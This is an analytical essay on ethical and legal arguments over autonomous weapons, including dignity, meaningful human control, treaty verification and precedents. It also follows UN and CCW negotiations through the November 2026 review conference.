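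The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey is a more awkward critic for campaigners because she supports a ban. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) accepted that these weapons violate dignity, but concluded that other weapons do too and that dignity should be only one argument among several. She preferred to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and don't understand what people are doing, though progress in AI since 2018 could weaken that argument more than the others.

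Birnbacher pointed out that the openness of the concept of dignity is useful because it has allowed bitter adversaries to agree on a text since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The concept hasn't persuaded everyone in this debate, however. Baker noticed that China's written submissions to the expert group included essentially all the standard objections to autonomous weapons except the one from dignity.

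The vagueness of "dignity" is a bigger problem for the philosophical argument than for a treaty. Diplomats could prohibit weapons that target people without defining dignity, just as the ban on mutilating corpses works without a theory of respect.

### Nonviolence and the proper way to kill

Pax Christi International works for nonviolence, so its arguing about who or what should kill may seem strange. Requiring a person to make the decision could suggest that killing is acceptable when a person decides on it.

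A pacifist can object to autonomous weapons without approving of killing by humans, by claiming only that the machine adds a second wrong to the first. Similarly, the movement's support for a nuclear ban does not mean it approves of conventional bombing. But without the claim about a second wrong, the pacifist has no particular reason to want a treaty on robots. Sharkey cites the view that human dignity requires the abolition of war altogether, but on its own that view is equally an objection to rifles.

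Baker warned that attempts to base the ethics of war on high ideals almost always end in pacifism, a result Pax Christi International could readily accept. He also argued that self-interested states obey only rules that fit the way they fight. This is a bigger problem for the campaign, because a treaty needs the agreement of governments that expect to go to war.

### What human control requires

If a person understands the situation, sets the target and can still stop the attack, it makes sense to say that the person decided and the weapon was a tool. Heyns had no objection to such a weapon on grounds of dignity, and thought armies might even have a duty to use it if it targeted well.

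Campaigners do not demand that a person fire every shot. Human Rights Watch (2025) told states in May that "absolute human control is not required". In a statement read out for the coalition in September 2025, Roos Boer of PAX supported draft provisions on whether users can predict, trace and explain what a weapon does, and on limits to its types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the scale of the attack.

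Users also need to be able to intervene in practice, and a kill switch helps only if the operator has time to press it. Human Rights Watch added that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on who is there at that moment, so limits that were sensible when they were set may be reckless a day later.

Heyns was more permissive. He imagined an enemy commander in a building full of civilians, where an army could either destroy the building or send in a small weapon to find and kill the commander. He thought the second option might count as meaningful human control, since a person had identified the target, the space was confined and the weapon would strike soon after release. The 2023 interfaith endorsers would probably still ban the weapon because it targets a person. Heyns also worried that armies would misuse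 such weapons elsewhere, and thought this risk might justify giving them up.

Governments disagree about the word "control", and some prefer "judgment". The expert group's draft text uses both, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The choice matters because a commander might use good judgment in sending a munition over an area for six hours but be unable to recall it. This might satisfy a rule that required only judgment, but probably not one that required control.

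The United States argues for human judgment rather than human control. According to a US paper of March 2026, human judgment over force "does not require manual human control of the weapon system", but does require broader human involvement in how, when, where and why the weapon is used. Independent Catholic News' *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* (2026) attributes the paper to the Department of Defense, although it may be a Congressional Research Service briefing. Campaigners don't ask for manual control either, so that part of the statement doesn't address their demands. The two sides still disagree about how much a person must know, and be able to stop, once the weapon is launched.

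Australia holds that the law of war contains no express requirement of human control. This is compatible with Asaro's claim that the requirement is implicit. In his account, the law requires combatants to interpret, weigh and show compassion, and so presupposes that they are human.

In 2025 Boer replied for the coalition that a rule on control should serve purposes beyond compliance with existing law, including marking what the international community finds ethically unacceptable. She regretted that the latest draft tied control more closely to compliance with the law of war and had dropped a general prohibition on weapons that lack such control. Early in 2026 Human Rights Watch asked for that prohibition again, along with a ban on systems that target people, and said the choice between the terms "control" and "judgment and control" mattered less than the substance. It also wanted states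 to restore a duty, dropped from the draft, to make the weapons' effects predictable and explainable.

### Three weapons under two demands

The interfaith demands of 2014 and 2023 give different answers for two of these three weapons.

| Weapon | 2014 demand | 2023 demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Ban, if read literally | Allow, with rules |
| Munition that circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it | Ban | Allow with rules if people can control it; otherwise ban |
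| Drone that attacks people it detects | Ban | Ban |

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's radar-guided Phalanx cannon, is the easiest autonomous weapon to justify, because destroying a missile violates no one's dignity.

The drone is also an easy case, but with the opposite result. Like the border sentry gun, it falls under both bans no matter how closely its operators watch it.

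How much control operators have over the radar munition depends on how they use it. They have a fair amount if they know that there is an air-defence battery in a stretch of empty desert, release the munition for twenty minutes within a five-kilometre box, and can call it off. If they release it for six hours over a city, it may find the radar at a civilian airport, or a military radar that the enemy has moved next to a hospital. The 2023 ban covers only weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, so the munition is probably legal because of the desert case, and the rules would have to forbid its use in the city. Human Rights Watch is wary of this reasoning because defenders of cluster munitions used to say that they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, and armies then fired them repeatedly into towns.

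Even in the desert, the munition may kill three people in a truck beside the radar without anyone having considered them as individuals. It homes in on a signal and never detects them, so on a natural reading it does not target people. Heyns's version of the dignity argument still covers them, because he included people who die incidentally. The 2023 demand probably doesn't, so their protection would depend on whatever rules states agreed for the munition.

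## The dispute over a treaty, and what the UN talks have produced

People can accept the dignity argument and still doubt that a treaty would help. Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force general and a Catholic, told Sadowski in 2021 that existing law and national weapons reviews were enough, and that a ban would be very hard to verify.

### Is existing law enough?

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon. It forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions to spare civilians, so a commander who releases a munition over a city for six hours, with little idea what it will hit, is probably breaking it already. On this view, a treaty would mostly repeat what armies must do anyway. The United States, Russia and Israel all relied on existing law in their 2024 replies to the UN Secretary-General.

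The United States made a fuller case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). US diplomats argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that proper use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. They preferred a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. Being easier to revise is an advantage, because AI has changed a great deal since the Geneva talks began and treaties are slow to amend.

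Supporters of a treaty reply that general principles leave the difficult decisions open. The law requires precautions, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised, or how well its operator must understand the software. Two armies could read the same law in good faith, and one could limit unsupervised searches to twenty minutes while the other allowed six hours. The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

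The argument from existing law fails against the proposed ban on targeting people. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so an autonomous weapon that reliably killed only combatants could be legal today. Pax Christi International and the other endorsers of the 2023 statement wanted to ban that weapon too, which better compliance with existing law would not achieve. Latiff's objection is therefore fairly strong against the argument from civilian harm but weak against the argument from dignity. Someone unmoved by the dignity argument could reasonably settle for good guidelines.

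National reviews are also a limited safeguard. The duty to carry them out comes from a 1977 protocol that neither the United States nor Israel has joined, although the United States reviews weapons under its own rules. Only a minority of governments are known to conduct reviews, and they rarely publish the results. A review may identify a weapon that a government's own lawyers consider illegal, but it cannot settle a disagreement between governments about what the law requires.

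### Could anyone verify a ban?

Latiff's point about verification is harder to answer. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone picks its own targets may depend on software that its operator can change in minutes. A drone's wreckage may not reveal whether a person chose the target. The ban on targeting people has the same problem, because engineers could take a drone that recognises tanks and retrain it to recognise soldiers.

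Governments have accepted weak verification before. The landmine treaty relies mainly on its members' own reports, and the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Rules on use are also easier to check than rules on possession, at least after an incident. If a munition hits a clinic far outside the area it was supposed to search, investigators can ask the commander what limits applied and demand the weapon's logs, though the army can alter the logs or refuse to cooperate.

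Latiff's alternative is no easier to verify, since outsiders cannot check a secret weapons review either. The difficulty of verification is therefore a poor reason to prefer existing law to a treaty, though it does justify expecting less from a treaty, particularly where cheating would bring a large military advantage.

### A treaty without the military powers

Frerichs compared the campaign to the one for the nuclear ban treaty, a precedent that opponents also like. The nuclear ban shows that most of the world's governments can adopt a treaty over the objections of the great powers, but also that those powers can stay out and ignore it. None of them appears to have dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. Its supporters hope that it will work slowly, through stigma and through pressure on allies and banks.

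The 1997 landmine treaty is a more encouraging precedent. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the members destroyed more than fifty million stockpiled mines and the open trade almost stopped. The United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines for about thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War. The same three powers refused to join the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, but it had some effect on companies in countries outside it. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

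Since the full-scale war in Ukraine began, Russia has used anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from the landmine treaty in 2025, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. They feared Russia, which had not given up either weapon, and thought they might need the banned weapons against it.

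Autonomous weapons look more like that difficult case than like landmines in 1997, when many officers already doubted that mines were worth using. Armed forces expect autonomy to become more useful, especially where an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone. The United States, Russia and China joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties by May 2026, but few armies had planned to rely on those weapons.

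A treaty without the major powers could still restrain many other states. It could stop its members from making or exporting the banned weapons and give companies and engineers a reason to refuse the work. The two-tier approach would also restrict armies less than the landmine treaty did, because they could keep their missile defences and, under rules, some weapons that attack vehicles.

Public revulsion may be strong enough for a stigma to take hold. A survey published in October 2026 found that 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). However, the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents did not have to weigh the treaty's possible disadvantages in a war. Such a treaty would probably restrain middle-sized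 armies and arms exporters but have little effect on a war between the largest powers.

### Consensus in Geneva or a vote elsewhere

Japan gave a good reason for keeping the talks in Geneva when it told the UN in 2024 that rules will be effective only if all the relevant states agree to them, including those with advanced technology. Russia and North Korea voted against the latest General Assembly text on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. As 日本時事新聞 argues, a treaty without them would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

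But consensus does not guarantee participation, because a government can spend years weakening a draft protocol and then decline to join it. The CCW has also produced little lately. Its newest protocol dates from 2003. Delegations at its 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, although they had agreed on a shortened format beforehand.

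Supporters of earlier treaties went outside the CCW when talks there fell short. In 1996, CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they finished the following year. In November 2006, governments at a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway announced separate talks the same month, and governments adopted a treaty in 2008.

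Neither treaty came out of the General Assembly. Campaigners therefore have a third route besides Geneva and New York, though it needs a government willing to lead and pay for the talks. The Assembly has the advantage of including every UN member, whereas the CCW has only 128 parties. No state would have a veto in the Assembly or in talks led by a government, but the major military powers would probably not join a treaty made either way.

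### The General Assembly since 2023

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December and has taken up the subject every year since.

| Year | Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Resolution 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Collect the views of states and others |
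| 2024 | Resolution 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold consultations in New York |
| 2025 | Resolution 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finish the elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | Draft resolution, committee vote | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations in the CCW |

The 2026 vote took place on 29 October in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

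Support has stayed high while the requests have become more demanding. The main change is that the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against those of 2025 and 2026. Although 163 states voted for negotiating "an instrument", they did not necessarily vote for a treaty, because an instrument can be non-binding. The Assembly has also kept sending the subject back to the forum where Russia and the United States can block it.

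The Assembly came closest to a process of its own with the New York consultations of May 2025. Countries outside the CCW could take part, but the consultations had no mandate to negotiate.

### The expert group's text

From 2023, the parties gave the expert group a narrower job than drafting a treaty, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted guidelines to work on the same text. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing under that resolution, calls the mandate "a carefully crafted formula".

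The Dutch chair produced successive versions of a "rolling text". The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Agreement on it was provisional, so any state could reopen a paragraph until the whole text was settled.

In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 governments that the text was already good enough to negotiate from. A year later, more than 70 governments held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned in 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

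The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under the agreed elements, responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. States should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

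These limits would help with the radar-hunting munition over a city. But they set no maximum time or area, and the text contains no ban that goes beyond existing law. In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross complained that the group had merely reaffirmed general principles because it could not agree on specific prohibitions and restrictions. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text.

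### The review conference of November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva with very different plans for the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed two years. The United States wanted a five-year mandate.

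| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations, particularly the European Union, speak. Russia then blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

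Support for a treaty was nonetheless broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint. Swissinfo, excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reported nearly 100 states in favor and named the United States among the opponents.

The most detailed account of the last night is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates told him. By Thursday evening, objectors had put brackets, which mark disagreement, around all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then gave up the commitment to a protocol, and at about two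 on Saturday morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the version of the final document that the UN disarmament office posted as adopted matches this account. It leaves the instrument's nature open and does not mention negotiation. In its 2028 report, the expert group must recommend by consensus what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

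The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called the result "a significant step forward". It is some progress, since the group must now write an instrument rather than only list its elements, and has two years instead of three. The word "elaborate" does not necessarily rule out a treaty. But Russia and the United States can each still prevent the text from becoming binding, and neither has promised anything in return for the majority's concessions.

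Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The agreed mandate did not meet this standard, but states that wanted a treaty accepted it, perhaps because the alternative was no mandate.

The outcome partly meets one of the 2023 interfaith demands, in which Pax Christi International and the other endorsers asked for regulation to protect meaningful human control over weapons with limited autonomy. The conference formally endorsed the September elements, which include the sort of limits on targets, time and area that the endorsers had in mind, but the elements are not binding.

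States have not agreed to either of the bans the endorsers asked for, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Both bans could still enter the draft when the expert group meets from 1 to 5 March 2027, if no government objects.
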